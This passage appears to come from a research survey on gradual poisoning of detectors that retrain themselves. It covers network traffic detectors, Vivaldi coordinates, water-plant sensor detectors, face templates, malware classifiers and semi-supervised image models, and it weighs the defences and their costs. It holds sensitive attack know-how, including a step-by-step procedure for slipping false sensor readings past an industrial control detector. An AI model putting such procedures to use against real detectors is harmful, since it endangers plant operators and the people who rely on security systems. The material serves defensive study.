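Nelson used simulated traffic for the multi-week tests. He had six months of real Abilene data, but the traffic changed so much that the detector often performed badly from one week to the next even without an attack. The simulated traffic had regular daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional harmless surges. He argues that this is the ideal case for the detector, so an attack that succeeds here should worry operators of real networks. That is reasonable, but the simulated traffic had no long-term drift, so the detector had no need to retrain. The experiment shows that weekly filtering doesn't prevent slow poisoning, but it doesn't show how many weeks an attack would take on a real network.

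### Why the filter protects this detector less

Bootstrapping retraining limits how far each point can move a centroid detector, but it doesn't limit how far each point can move the traffic detector. The traffic detector measures only a point's distance from the normal surface, so it accepts a point on the surface however far along it the point lies.

An original calculation for the simplest case, with a single normal direction, shows how much this matters. Suppose n training points have standard deviation σ along that direction and almost no spread at right angles to it. The attacker adds one point at a distance L along the normal direction and q off it, where q is the most the detector allows. The normal direction then tilts by about

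(Lq/n) / (σ² + L²/n) radians

If L is an ordinary distance such as σ, the tilt is about q/(nσ), so a single point's influence falls as 1/n, as it does for a centroid detector. But the attacker does best with L = σ√n, which gives a tilt of q/(2σ√n). A week of Abilene data has 2,016 measurements, so a point at that distance has about 22 times as much influence as one at σ. It would also lie 45 standard deviations out, which may be more traffic than the links can carry, although the filter itself wouldn't stop it.

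The limit for an attacker who supplies only part of the data doesn't apply to network links either. Kloft and Laskov's formula, ν/(1 − ν), assumes that honest points arrive separately from attack points and pull the centre back. On a network link, the detector measures honest traffic and chaff added together, so every point in the poisoned week can be partly malicious. The attacker is limited by how much chaff he can send without being noticed, and the share of training points he contaminates is a poor measure of that.

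The prediction about forgetting roughly fits Nelson's results. A centroid detector that replaces all its data at every retraining never becomes harder to move, and the traffic detector likewise kept getting worse as the attack went on. But these results can't confirm that the surface's tilt grows linearly, because the miss rate doesn't measure how far the surface has tilted.

### The robust version

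The defence, called Antidote, still uses a normal surface but fits it differently. Ordinary principal component analysis looks for directions with a large variance, which a few extreme points can greatly increase. Antidote instead measures spread by the median distance from the median. Making an extreme point more extreme doesn't change this number, and an attacker would have to control half the data to push it to an arbitrary value. Antidote also sets its alarm threshold from medians, using a distribution that allows for more large deviations than a bell curve.

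On clean data, Antidote performed slightly worse than the ordinary detector, but with 5 per cent chaff it was already better. In the one-week tests, attackers evaded Antidote about half as often as the ordinary detector at any given level of chaff.

It also did much better against the slow attacks. With weekly growth of 1 or 2 per cent, it still missed fewer than 20 per cent of floods after ten weeks, and it rejected about 9 per cent of the chaff. With growth of 5 or 15 per cent, its miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because it rejected more and more of the chaff from the next training set. The same filtering rule had failed to stop these attacks on the ordinary detector. It worked better here because a moderate amount of accepted chaff did less damage to the detector that filtered the next batch.

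These results may make Antidote look safer than it is, because Nelson used attacks designed for the ordinary detector. The attacker with complete knowledge of the network was most successful against the ordinary detector and least successful against Antidote. Nelson had calculated that attacker's chaff to increase variance, a measure Antidote doesn't use. He leaves open what the best attack on Antidote would be. The slowest attacks were also still making some progress, although their effect seemed to be levelling off.

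### Computers that estimate their distances

File-sharing programs work faster if they download from computers they can reach with little delay. Measuring the delay between every pair of computers would take too many messages, so a network coordinate system gives each computer a position on an imaginary map. The distance between two positions predicts how long a message takes to travel from one computer to the other and back.

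In Vivaldi, a widely used system, the computers work out these positions among themselves. Each one regularly contacts others, requests their coordinates and measures the actual delay. If the map puts two computers too far apart, the one that measured the delay moves its own position closer to the other, and if they are too close, it moves away. A malicious computer can disrupt this by reporting false coordinates or delaying its replies.

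Earlier researchers had proposed filters to reject implausible reports. In 2009, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, described how to get round this kind of defence, and Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues extended the work in a longer paper with the same main title. They traced similar attacks on outlier detection back to 1987, but believed they were the first to demonstrate one on network coordinates. The attacker's computers lie by a small amount each time and keep lying in the same direction. This defeated all three defences in the longer paper:

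- The first filter compares a report with past accepted reports. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new value lies from the average relative to the usual variation.
- The second uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the next value from earlier ones and rejects reports that differ too much from the prediction. A group of trusted computers, which communicate only with one another, sets the filter's parameters for everybody else.
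- The third, Veracity, doesn't use statistics of past reports. Other computers act as witnesses and check a claimed position against their own measurements. The system accepts the claim if most witnesses find an error below a threshold.

Small lies pass the first two filters because each accepted report affects what the filter expects next, which is also why attack points pass a centroid detector. Veracity fails because it tolerates some error in any claim, and the attacker keeps each lie within that tolerance. The trusted computers didn't prevent the attack on the Kalman filter, probably because they only help to define how much change is normal and don't check whether a particular report is true.

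Chan-Tin and colleagues tested the first filter on PlanetLab, a research network of computers. They measured the error in the predicted delay as a fraction of the actual delay. With no attackers, the median error was 0.11. When 5 per cent of the computers were malicious and sent gradually misleading reports that passed the filter, it rose to 0.28 after two hours and 0.57 after 14 hours. An older attack that used random false reports had never pushed the median error above 0.22, even with no filter and more than 10 per cent of computers malicious.

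Chan-Tin and colleagues attacked the Kalman filter by pushing two groups of computers in opposite directions until the map showed two separate clusters. Computers that were actually close together could then appear far apart, yet the median error hardly rose. An operator who watched only this number would probably have missed the attack. The same attack also split a network protected by Veracity.

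The centroid model's limit on an attacker with a small share of the data doesn't directly apply here either, because it assumes that honest data stay in one place. Honest computers in Vivaldi calculate their positions from what others report, so once an attacker has moved some of them, they pass on wrong coordinates too. The real delays they measure correct some of the error, but nothing fixes the map itself in place.

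The attack slowed down, with the median error rising by about 0.085 an hour in the first two hours and about 0.024 an hour after that. It may have been approaching a limit, as it would in the centroid model, but two measurements aren't enough to tell.

### False readings in a water plant

An industrial control system opens valves and runs pumps based on sensor readings. If an attacker makes a sensor report that a full tank is nearly empty, the controller will keep adding water until the tank overflows. A detector can flag the false reading if it doesn't fit the other signals.

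In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) tested whether an attacker could train the detector to accept a false reading before using it in an attack. They used recordings from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a small working plant with 51 sensor and equipment signals. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Earlier researchers had shown why such detectors need retraining. They compared two recordings from one testbed and found that the plant had changed so much that a detector trained on the old data was useless.

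The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that flags readings it reproduces poorly. It worked on short stretches of readings and raised an alarm if the largest error across the signals stayed above a threshold for a set period. Kravchik and colleagues scaled normal readings to a range from −0.5 to 0.5 and usually set the threshold at 0.2, one fifth of that range. They retrained the detector only on data that raised no alarm, combining the newly accepted readings with the last part of the original training data.

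The attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. The controller and the detector both see his false readings, so he can't show the detector a harmless signal while giving the controller a dangerous one. To keep the poison below the threshold, he tries it first on his own copy of the detector:

1. He starts with the normal signal and proposes a false signal halfway between it and the target.
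2. If the copy raises an alarm, he makes the step smaller and tries again.
3. If the copy accepts the signal, he adds it to the poison, retrains the copy and tries a larger step from the new position.
4. If the retrained copy starts to raise alarms on normal data, he adds some clean readings to the poison.
5. He stops when the copy accepts the target.

Each poisoning sample must cover at least one full cycle of the signal. The detector looks at overlapping stretches, so changing one reading also affects the predictions for its neighbours. Kravchik and colleagues also tried a more complicated method, which works backwards through the training steps to calculate how a change in the poison would alter the trained network.

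They tested the attack on seven false water-level readings. The table shows how many samples the simpler method needed when the detector processed 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time. An asterisk marks results for which they lowered the threshold to 0.1.

| Event | False water level | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3* | Rises slowly | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | Jumps to dangerously high | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
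| 16* | Falls slowly | 3 | failed | failed | failed |
| 31* | Drops below its low setting | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| 32 | Jumps to dangerously high | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 33 | Jumps above its high setting | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| 36 | Drops to dangerously low | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

The simpler method succeeded in 25 of 28 cases and the more complicated one in 20. The more complicated method never succeeded against event 31, and it succeeded against event 16 only with the shortest stretches.

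An attack that needs few samples can still be slow. The detector in these tests retrained after every sample, and the attacker had to wait for each retraining before taking the next step. If a plant retrained its detector once a week, an attack with 39 samples would take about nine months, and by then the process might have changed enough to make the early poisoned samples useless.

The threshold had a large effect. At 0.2, the attacker needed only one or two samples for the two slow changes, events 3 and 16, whatever the length of the stretches. At 0.1, the attack usually became impossible for event 16. Similarly, a smaller radius makes the attack harder in the centroid model. Lowering the threshold usually causes more false alarms, but Kravchik and colleagues found that they could lower it to 0.05 on this data set without causing any. Some of the attacks at 0.2 therefore succeeded against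 a detector that was looser than necessary.

Having the detector examine longer stretches of readings also made most attacks harder. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, fell only from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.82 and 0.83 with stretches of 10 to 40. On artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues also ran two detectors side by side and raised an alarm if either flagged the data. The simpler attack method needed eight samples to get a change of 0.5 past a detector with stretches of 2 and five to get it past one with stretches of 22, but 62 to get it past both at once.

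### Two papers, opposite conclusions

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, written earlier in 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai found that the same type of detector resisted all ten events they tried. When they made the false readings smaller, four of the ten got past the detector, one of them without any poison. Adding two more signals to the detector stopped three of these, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped the fourth.

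The extra signals can't explain why the later attacks succeeded. In the later paper, events 33 and 36 got past a detector that used the same four signals and threshold as the one that had resisted them. The later detector reproduced normal data more accurately, and its retraining differed slightly. The attacks also differed. The earlier paper used sensor readings recorded while the plant was under attack, which contain only the false values, and the researchers couldn't reliably reconstruct the true ones. For the later paper, they created false readings by altering recordings of normal operation. Neither paper tests which of these changes mattered.

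At least one of the later attacks, the successful version of event 32, must have been milder than the original. The later detector can't output a value above 1. If both papers scaled the data by the same normal range, this corresponds to 1.5 on the earlier paper's scale, where normal readings run from 0 to 1. The recorded reading in event 32 reached 1.814 on that scale, so the detector would have been wrong by at least 0.31, however much poisoned data it had learned from, and would have raised an alarm if the reading lasted long enough.

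Unlike the centroid model, in which an attacker with enough points and retrainings can reach any target, the autoencoder has an absolute limit set by its last layer. Kravchik and colleagues found that, given unlimited time, they could poison the detector to accept any artificial signal within that limit, but none beyond it.

Larger changes also aren't always harder for the attacker to make. In tests on an artificial wave, the attacker could raise the lowest part by up to 0.9, because the false values stayed within the normal range, but could raise the highest part by at most 0.5. At the bottom of the wave, the largest changes even took slightly fewer samples than smaller ones, perhaps because the false signal had come to resemble the normal peak.

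For small changes, the results are closer to the theory. In the tests on artificial signals in *Can't Boil This Frog*, where the detector kept its old training data, the number of poisoning samples rose roughly linearly with both the size of the change and the size of the original training set. The formula for a centroid detector that discards nothing, n(e^D − 1), behaves the same way when D is small. Reaching a change of 0.4 took more poison than there was original training data. Beyond 0.4, the attack failed because the poison or normal data set off an alarm.

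All the water-plant tests used recordings, so the plant couldn't react to the poisoned readings. In a real plant, a false water level makes the controller open a valve or stop a pump, which changes other readings and may cause damage before the attacker is ready. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) added tests on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. It reports that poisoning a system is challenging when the controller keeps responding to the sensors.

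## Does the same weakness appear in face recognition and malware detectors that label their own training data?

Yes, face recognition systems that update themselves share the centroid detector's weakness, and an attacker can often exploit it with ten images or fewer. Malware classifiers that train on their own labels can go wrong even without an attacker. Requiring a classifier to be confident before it learns from its own labels doesn't solve the problem, because a chain of unlabelled examples can still lead it to give one class's label to examples of another.

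### Face templates that update themselves

A face recognition system stores a template, a numerical description of the user's face, and compares each new image with it. Faces age and lighting varies, so some systems update the template over time. The simplest method, self-update, adds a new image to the stored data if it matches the current template closely enough. *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?* (Roli, 2012) describes the usual precaution of setting a very strict threshold for updates to keep out impostors' images.

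Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, showed that a deliberate attack can get round this precaution. Their system is a centroid detector that averages ten images of each user and lets a person in if their image lies within a fixed distance of the average. It learns from the image only if it lies within a second, smaller distance. They set the larger distance to let in about 1 per cent of impostors, and the smaller one to exclude all the impostors in their validation images.

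The attacker claims to be the victim and shows the camera printed pictures of faces, each a little more like his own than the last. He wants the system to eventually accept his real face. He knows the victim's template and both thresholds, and the victim doesn't use the system during the attack. Biggio and colleagues used Kloft and Laskov's results to work out the best pictures, and simulated the attack for all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim among 40 people.

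When the system removed the mean at each update, most attackers needed 10 to 20 images to replace the victim's template with their own. But the system accepted the attacker's real face 10 to 20 per cent of the time after only five images, and nearly 50 per cent of the time for most victims after ten. It rejected the victims themselves hardly more often after five images, but most of them much more often after ten.

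With n = 10, the linear formula for this rule implies that the two faces lay one to two update radii apart. If the system discards nothing, the exponential formula gives a minimum of about 17 to 64 images for the same distances. Biggio and colleagues did find that the attack took many more images in that case, although the attacker's chances still rose noticeably after the first few. Starting with five images of the victim instead of ten halved the effort under both rules. (The formulas printed in the paper divide by the threshold score, when they should divide by the distance that corresponds to it.)

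These distances are much larger than those for the web exploits, which lay less than 0.18 radii outside the boundary. The attack is still short because the template is an average of only ten images, so each new image makes up about a tenth of it.

The strict update threshold also prevented any template updates for most users during normal use, because no genuine image matched closely enough. An attacker can design images that do match, so in these tests the threshold blocked most genuine images and let the poisoned ones through. If the victim kept using the system during an attack, few genuine images would get through to pull the template back.

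An attacker doesn't need to know the template exactly. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes an attacker who has only a similar photograph of the victim, perhaps from a social network. The system's template was the average of the latest five accepted images. In the one example shown, the attacker used 14 images to replace the template, and had a high chance of getting in after about half of them. The victim soon lost access, which could reveal the attack. The paper suggests that storing several templates per user would reduce this side effect, but in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), the attack also worked against systems with several templates.

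### Neural face recognition

Newer systems use a neural network to turn a photograph into hundreds or thousands of features. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, tested three such networks with ten initial images per user. Their model system uses the same threshold for access and for updates, which they describe as common practice, so it adds every image it accepts to the template. It never removes any. They cite Apple's Face ID as a product that learns from successful log-ins, but they did not attack it.

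The attacker has one photograph of the victim and knows the network and the threshold, but not the stored template. He has to stand in front of the camera because he can't feed digital images into the device. He wears glasses with a coloured pattern that makes the network's description of his face resemble the victim's. Later patterns change his appearance less, so the accepted images move gradually towards his real face.

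Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the glasses on photographs of 1,000 attacker-victim pairs. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's photographs without glasses. The table gives the range of success rates across the three networks.

| How the system judges a new face | After 1 accepted image | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
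| The same, with recent images counting more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Distance from the nearest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| The same, with recent images counting more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| One-class support vector machine | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| The same, with recent images counting more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

Giving recent images more weight is a mild form of forgetting, and it sped up the early stages of the attack against every type of system. However, it lowered the attack's success rate against the support vector machine after ten images.

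The system that looks for the nearest stored image was by far the easiest to poison. A single new image near the edge of the accepted region can extend that region by almost a full radius, however many genuine images the system holds. A larger training set does protect a centroid detector, because averaging reduces the effect of each new point, but this system does not average its images.

The victims could still log in throughout these attacks. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier work partly to the larger number of initial images and partly to their system never discarding any. The operator of such a system couldn't rely on a rise in false rejections to reveal the attack.

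The attack succeeded much less often when the attacker designed the glasses on a different network from the one he was attacking, with success rates of 5 to 30 per cent after ten images. Most failures occurred at the start, because the glasses never produced an image that the system would accept. Lovisotto and colleagues still helped the attacker in these tests by using the target system to estimate which images were likely to pass.

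### Looking for a consistent direction

Lovisotto and colleagues also proposed detecting the attack by measuring the direction from the centre of the template to each new image and comparing the directions of consecutive images. Attack images have similar directions because they all lie towards the attacker's face, whereas genuine images usually lie in different directions.

But some genuine changes, such as a new beard or a pair of sunglasses, can also move a whole series of images the same way. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore tested the method on more than 1.1 million genuine updates, grouped so that each series shared an age range, a pose, facial hair or glasses. They set the threshold so that the share of attack updates the method missed equalled the share of genuine updates it wrongly flagged. This error rate was between 5.4 and 7.9 per cent over all the groups, depending on the network,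 and 11 to 15 per cent for users with glasses.

By the second image, the system with this threshold had detected more than 99 per cent of attacks and was accepting the attacker's real face less than 6 per cent of the time.

The false alarms could be a nuisance. At an error rate of 7.7 per cent, a phone that its owner unlocks 50 times a day would flag about four genuine updates daily, though perhaps fewer if the owner's appearance varies more than it did within each test series. The method also needs two images to compare, and waiting for the second is often too late for a system that matches the nearest stored image. The result of under 6 per cent comes from the system that uses an average. The simulated attackers also did not vary their direction. Varying it would slow the attack but make it harder to spot.

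### Malware classifiers that poison themselves

A malware classifier learns from examples of both harmless and malicious programs. New malware appears constantly, and labelling it by hand is slow and expensive. Some classifiers therefore train on pseudo-labels, which a model gives to its own training data in place of human labels.

*DroidEvolver* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes an Android malware detector that labels its own training data. It runs several models and uses their combined prediction as the pseudo-label. When one model drifts away from the others, the system treats it as out of date and updates it to agree with them. This works as long as the majority is right, but if most of the models misclassify a new kind of malware, the system retrains the one that still detects it to agree with the rest.

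Xu and colleagues trained the detector on 6,286 apps from 2011 and tested it on 57,539 apps from the next five years. They reported an F-measure (F1 score) of 95.27 per cent, which fell by an average of only 1.06 per cent a year. At that rate, it would be about 90 per cent after five years with no human labels.

In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) reached a very different conclusion after removing sources of experimental bias from the evaluation. They found that although nobody had tampered with the data, performance soon began to fall because the detector made mistakes and then trained on them. They call this self-poisoning and describe its effects as catastrophic.

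A high share of malware in the test data can make pseudo-labels look better than they are. About 51 per cent of the apps in the 2019 data set were malicious, presumably far more than a detector would meet in ordinary use. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of malware and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless apps. If half of all apps are malicious, only about 5 per cent of its "malicious" labels are wrong. If one app in ten is malicious, a third of the "malicious" labels it trains on are wrong, even though its error rates are the same.

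A false alarm only removes one point from an anomaly detector's training data. A classifier that trains on both classes adds every false alarm to its training data as an example of malware, and every piece of malware it misses as an example of a harmless program.

A hypothetical malware classifier with one feature shows how such mistakes spread. Harmless apps score 0 on average and malicious apps score 4. The classifier gives each app the label of the nearer average, so the boundary is at 2. A new malware family scores 1.9, and the classifier labels it harmless. If this family makes up a quarter of the new data labelled harmless, and the classifier recalculates the harmless average from that data, the average rises to 0.475 and the boundary moves to about 2.24. The classifier then also labels a malware family that scores 2.2 as harmless, although it would have caught that family before.

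Kan and colleagues built a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, and tested how much pseudo-label error its updates could tolerate. They recommend training only on high-quality pseudo-labels and still consider the general approach promising. Such a filter removes doubtful cases, but it may miss malware that closely resembles harmless apps, because the detector can mislabel it with high confidence.

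More recent methods use the unlabelled data more carefully to try to prevent self-poisoning. *ADAPT* (2025) applies different rules to the pseudo-labels of malware and harmless software, based on the observation that malware changes more. It also trains on blends of existing examples, which makes the model's confidence a better guide to whether its predictions are correct. The paper still describes designing a practical method of this kind as a significant challenge.

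In *LFreeDA*, Li and Bertino (2025) turn Windows programs into images and train on labelled and unlabelled ones together before assigning any pseudo-labels, whereas earlier methods labelled new data using a model trained only on old data. Li and Bertino then remove pseudo-labels that look unreliable. They report that on two benchmarks with controlled changes in the malware, performance held up without human labelling.

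This is encouraging evidence about malware that changes over time, but resisting an attacker who deliberately tries to mislead the retraining is a different problem. Attackers may also target drift detectors, the programs that warn when a classifier's data have changed. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) examine such attacks in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. They note that drift detectors use different techniques from malware classifiers, so results about one may not carry over to the other.

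### A chain of unlabelled images

Carlini (2021) developed an attack on pseudo-labels in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, which often come from the internet. The model first learns from the labelled examples, then guesses labels, called pseudo-labels, for the rest. In one popular method, UDA, a guess counts as a label once the model is at least 95 per cent confident in it. The model trains on these guesses, becomes confident about more examples, and repeats the process.

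The attacker wants the model to give a particular image the wrong label, but he can only add unlabelled images. He adds a series that changes gradually from a correctly labelled image of the class he wants into the target image. The model learns to label the first image correctly, which makes it more confident in giving the next, very similar image the same label, and the label spreads along the series to the target. In one run on ten classes of small images, the model learned the first image after about ten passes through the data and began to mislabel the target around pass 80.

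Carlini tried the attack on three data sets and three leading training methods. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time when the added images made up 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled data, and 91 per cent of the time when they made up 0.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 images, 0.1 per cent is about 50 images. The models' accuracy on other images did not fall, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the attack.

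Each of these combinations had only eight trials. A larger experiment with 1,600 models gave a success rate of 51 per cent, but Carlini had shortened the training to save time. Success also depended heavily on the images. The attack worked in 85 per cent of cases for the easiest target labels and in only 25 per cent for "horse". Carlini could not explain why some images were much easier to attack than others.

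More accurate training methods were easier to attack. Older methods that reached about 60 per cent accuracy were rarely vulnerable, perhaps because they learned less from the unlabelled data. When Carlini made the newer methods less accurate, the attack succeeded less often against them. More labelled examples also made the attack less successful in some cases. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the MixMatch method five times out of eight with 40 labels and once out of eight with 4,000. Against FixMatch, the most accurate method, it succeeded seven times out of eight in both cases.

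### How the chain differs from poisoning an anomaly detector

In both attacks, each accepted point makes the model more likely to accept the next. An anomaly detector discards any point that arrives too early, but semi-supervised learning keeps the images it can't yet label confidently and tries them again on the next pass. The attacker can therefore submit the whole chain of images at once, and the model labels them over successive passes in a single training run. Infrequent retraining slows an attack on a centroid detector, but it wouldn't interrupt this one.

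If the classifier uses a confidence threshold, the boundary is no longer the best place for an attack point. A classifier with a threshold of 95 per cent does not train on an image to which it assigns only a 51 per cent probability of belonging to a class, so an attack image has no effect until training on neighbouring images has raised the model's confidence in it. Like the stricter radius for updating face templates, the threshold can slow the attack. But it stays the same as the chain advances, and each accepted image raises the model's confidence in the next.

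A second class does make the attacker's task harder. Unlike an anomaly detector, which has no malicious examples to limit how far its boundary moves, a classifier has examples on the other side, and the target image naturally resembles some of them. The chain can therefore stall, and in some of Carlini's failed attacks the label spread nine tenths of the way to the target and then stopped because the model's labels had become fixed.

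With more than two classes, the chain can also fail because the model becomes confident that an image in the middle belongs to a third class, and that label then spreads in both directions. Carlini saw this when he tested an attacker who didn't know any of the labelled images and so couldn't be sure the chain started from one. Even when the attacker supplied 1 per cent of the unlabelled data, only about half of these attacks produced the label he wanted. The target still got a wrong label every time, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to avoid detection.

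A chain can succeed with few images because a neural network can change its answer for one small region without changing its answers elsewhere, whereas a centroid detector has to move its whole sphere. An attacker who supplies 0.1 per cent of the centroid detector's data, spread evenly, can keep its centre only about 0.001 radii away from where it started. This limit comes from averaging, so it doesn't protect a flexible classifier.

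This flexibility also rules out the exact calculations that work for a centroid. Carlini tried several ways to calculate the best spacing of the images, but none worked because the effect of each image depended on which others were present. Operators therefore have no known minimum number of images to rely on. Carlini tested only pictures, and a chain of programs might be harder to build, since a blend of two programs' features may not correspond to any program that exists.

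## Which safeguards can be added, and what does each cost?

To stop gradual poisoning, a safeguard must use something that accepted attack points can't change, or can change only slowly. The false-positive cut-off and the check for face images that keep pulling a template in one direction both do this. Operators can also add a fixed reference, a second check on the data or a limit on each data source. Figures below without a citation are original calculations for the centroid detector.

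### Why a limit on each step is not enough

Bootstrapping retraining limits how far the centre can move in each update but not in total, and a stricter limit on each update has the same flaw. Suppose the operator lets the centre move at most 0.01 radii each night. The 20 web exploits that Kloft and Laskov measured lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker who moves the centre by the full limit every night reaches the nearest exploit after six nights and the farthest after 18. After a year, he could have moved the centre 3.65 radii without exceeding the nightly limit.

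The operator could tighten the limit over time, but the total stays bounded only if the limits shrink fast enough:

| Largest move allowed (radii) | Total after 10 updates | After 100 | After 1,000 | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 every time | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 | none |
| 0.01 divided by the number of the update | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.075 | none |
| 0.01, then half as much each time | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.02 |

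The halving schedule keeps every one of the 20 exploits out, but after the first week the detector has practically stopped learning.

### Limiting the total distance

The operator can instead store the first centre, c₀, and refuse any update that would move the current centre more than K radii from c₀. The detector then never accepts a point more than 1 + K radii from c₀. An attacker therefore cannot get a target point accepted if it lies more than K radii outside the original boundary, no matter how many points he sends, how much of the traffic he controls or how well he knows the system.

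With K = 0.05, all 20 exploits stay out. With K = 0.1, four of them come within reach.

The limit also applies to honest change. In the earlier bell-curve example, after a lasting shift of 0.3 radii in normal behaviour, a detector that never learns flags 1.1 per cent of honest data, one with K = 0.05 flags 0.7 per cent, and one with no limit returns to 0.1 per cent. After a shift of 0.6 radii, the limited detector flags about 7 per cent.

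Chance can also use up part of a small limit on how far the mean may move. With 100 features and 1,000 training points, the means of two unpoisoned training sets typically lie about 0.04 radii apart, so a limit of 0.05 would need a much larger training window to be workable.

The operator will eventually want to move the reference. If the operator resets it to the current centre every month, K limits how far the centre can move each month instead of in total, so K = 0.05 allows it to move up to 0.6 radii in a year. A new reference protects the detector only if someone has checked the data behind it without relying on the detector's own labels.

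### Pulling the centre back

A less strict version lets the centre move but keeps pulling it towards the reference. Barreno and colleagues proposed something similar in 2006. They called it regularisation, a standard statistical technique that penalises a model for departing from prior expectations. One example they give of such an expectation is a reasonable guess at the mean.

For the centroid detector, the new centre is the point c that minimises

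Σ‖xᵢ − c‖² + λ‖c − c₀‖²

where λ sets the strength of the pull. The solution is

c = (n·x̄ + λ·c₀) / (n + λ)

where x̄ is the mean of the n points in the window. This is the same as adding λ permanent honest points at c₀.

Now let the attacker fill the entire window, and call the farthest displacement he ever achieves D. Each of his points was at most one radius ahead of the centre when the detector accepted it, so x̄ lies at most D + 1 radii from c₀. The formula then gives D ≤ (D + 1)·n/(n + λ), and therefore

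D ≤ n/λ

Even an attacker who sends all the data can't move the centre more than one radius if λ equals the window size, or more than a tenth of a radius if λ is ten times the window size.

The safeguard also stops the detector from fully following honest changes. After a lasting shift, its centre moves only n/(n + λ) of the way. Keeping out the nearest of the 20 exploits requires a λ about 17 times the window size n, and the detector then follows only 5.5 per cent of any honest change, which is close to not retraining at all. Barreno and colleagues described the same trade-off in general terms. A learner that relies more on prior information leaves an attacker less room, but it also gives legitimate data less weight.

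### Retesting on known intrusions

Barreno and colleagues (2006) also suggested keeping a test set of known intrusions, variants of them, and random points that resemble them. If the detector misclassifies an unusually large number of these after retraining, someone may have tampered with its training. They described this idea as speculative and did not test it.

The test would have helped against the web attacks, because all 20 exploits came from a public toolkit and an operator could have included them all in the test set. Operators who run the test before deploying the new model can stop the attack before it does harm. They can also record how far each intrusion lies outside the boundary and treat a shrinking distance as a warning, before the detector accepts any intrusion.

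The test is much weaker when the attacker's target isn't in the set. Suppose a known intrusion lies 0.1 radii outside the boundary. The detector accepts it once the attacker has moved the centre 0.1 radii straight towards it, or 0.25 radii in a direction 60 degrees away. Moving the centre 0.25 radii straight towards any of the 20 exploits would be enough for the detector to accept that exploit. At angles above about 65 degrees, the detector never accepts the known intrusion, however far the centre moves. In data with hundreds of features, two unrelated directions are usually close to a right angle.

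Retesting slows adaptation to legitimate changes only when it raises an alarm, so it is one of the least disruptive safeguards. But someone has to maintain an up-to-date collection of intrusions to test against, and anomaly detection was appealing partly because it didn't need one.

### Voting among models from different times

Cretu and colleagues proposed a second judge in 2008. They reasoned that an attack usually appears in only a small part of a long recording, so a model trained on some other part should still find it abnormal. Their method works as follows:

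1. Divide the recording into slices of a few hours.
2. Train a separate small model, called a micro-model, on each slice.
3. Let every micro-model label each packet as normal or abnormal.
4. Keep the packet if the share of "abnormal" labels is at most a threshold V. Remove it otherwise.
5. Train the final detector on the packets that remain.

The test used 500 hours of traffic to three university hosts and two detectors that model short byte sequences. The first 300 hours were used to train 100 micro-models. Before the vote, one detector, Anagram, found none of the attacks in the test traffic on any host, because its training data contained the same attacks. After the vote it found all of them, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.01–0.07 per cent to 0.10–0.34 per cent. The other detector, Payl, improved less. On one host its detection rate rose from 0 to 77 per cent, but its false-positive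 rate also rose, from 0.8 to 6.6 per cent.

These are good results for intermittent attacks. Cretu and colleagues then put the same attack packet into every slice, and Anagram's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to between 29 and 38 per cent, because every micro-model was trained on that packet and classed it as normal.

For this case they suggested that several sites exchange models of the abnormal traffic they have removed. A site could then discard data that its own micro-models accept but another site has found abnormal. An attacker would have to run the same attack at all the sites at once to get round this. The exchange should help against a worm that attacks everybody, but it seems much less likely to help against gradual poisoning, because the attacker builds his points for one detector and has no reason to send them to any other site.

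### Keeping the vote up to date

In 2009, Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues extended the vote to a detector that keeps learning (*Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*). The detector uses the latest 25 micro-models, which cover about 75 hours. Each new micro-model replaces the oldest, and the system then rebuilds the final detector. Each update took a little over six minutes on the computer they used.

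They also measured what an operator loses by not updating, using two recordings made months apart at the same site. On the later traffic, the alert rate of a detector that never changed stayed at about 7 per cent. The updated detector's rate rose at first and then dropped below 1 per cent.

How quickly the system accepts a new kind of traffic depends on the threshold V. On one host V was 0.35, so traffic was accepted if at most eight of the 25 equally weighted micro-models labelled it abnormal. New legitimate traffic enters the final detector only after it has appeared in 17 slices, which takes about 51 hours. On another host V was 0.02, so a single abnormal label was enough to exclude traffic and the wait would be the full 75 hours.

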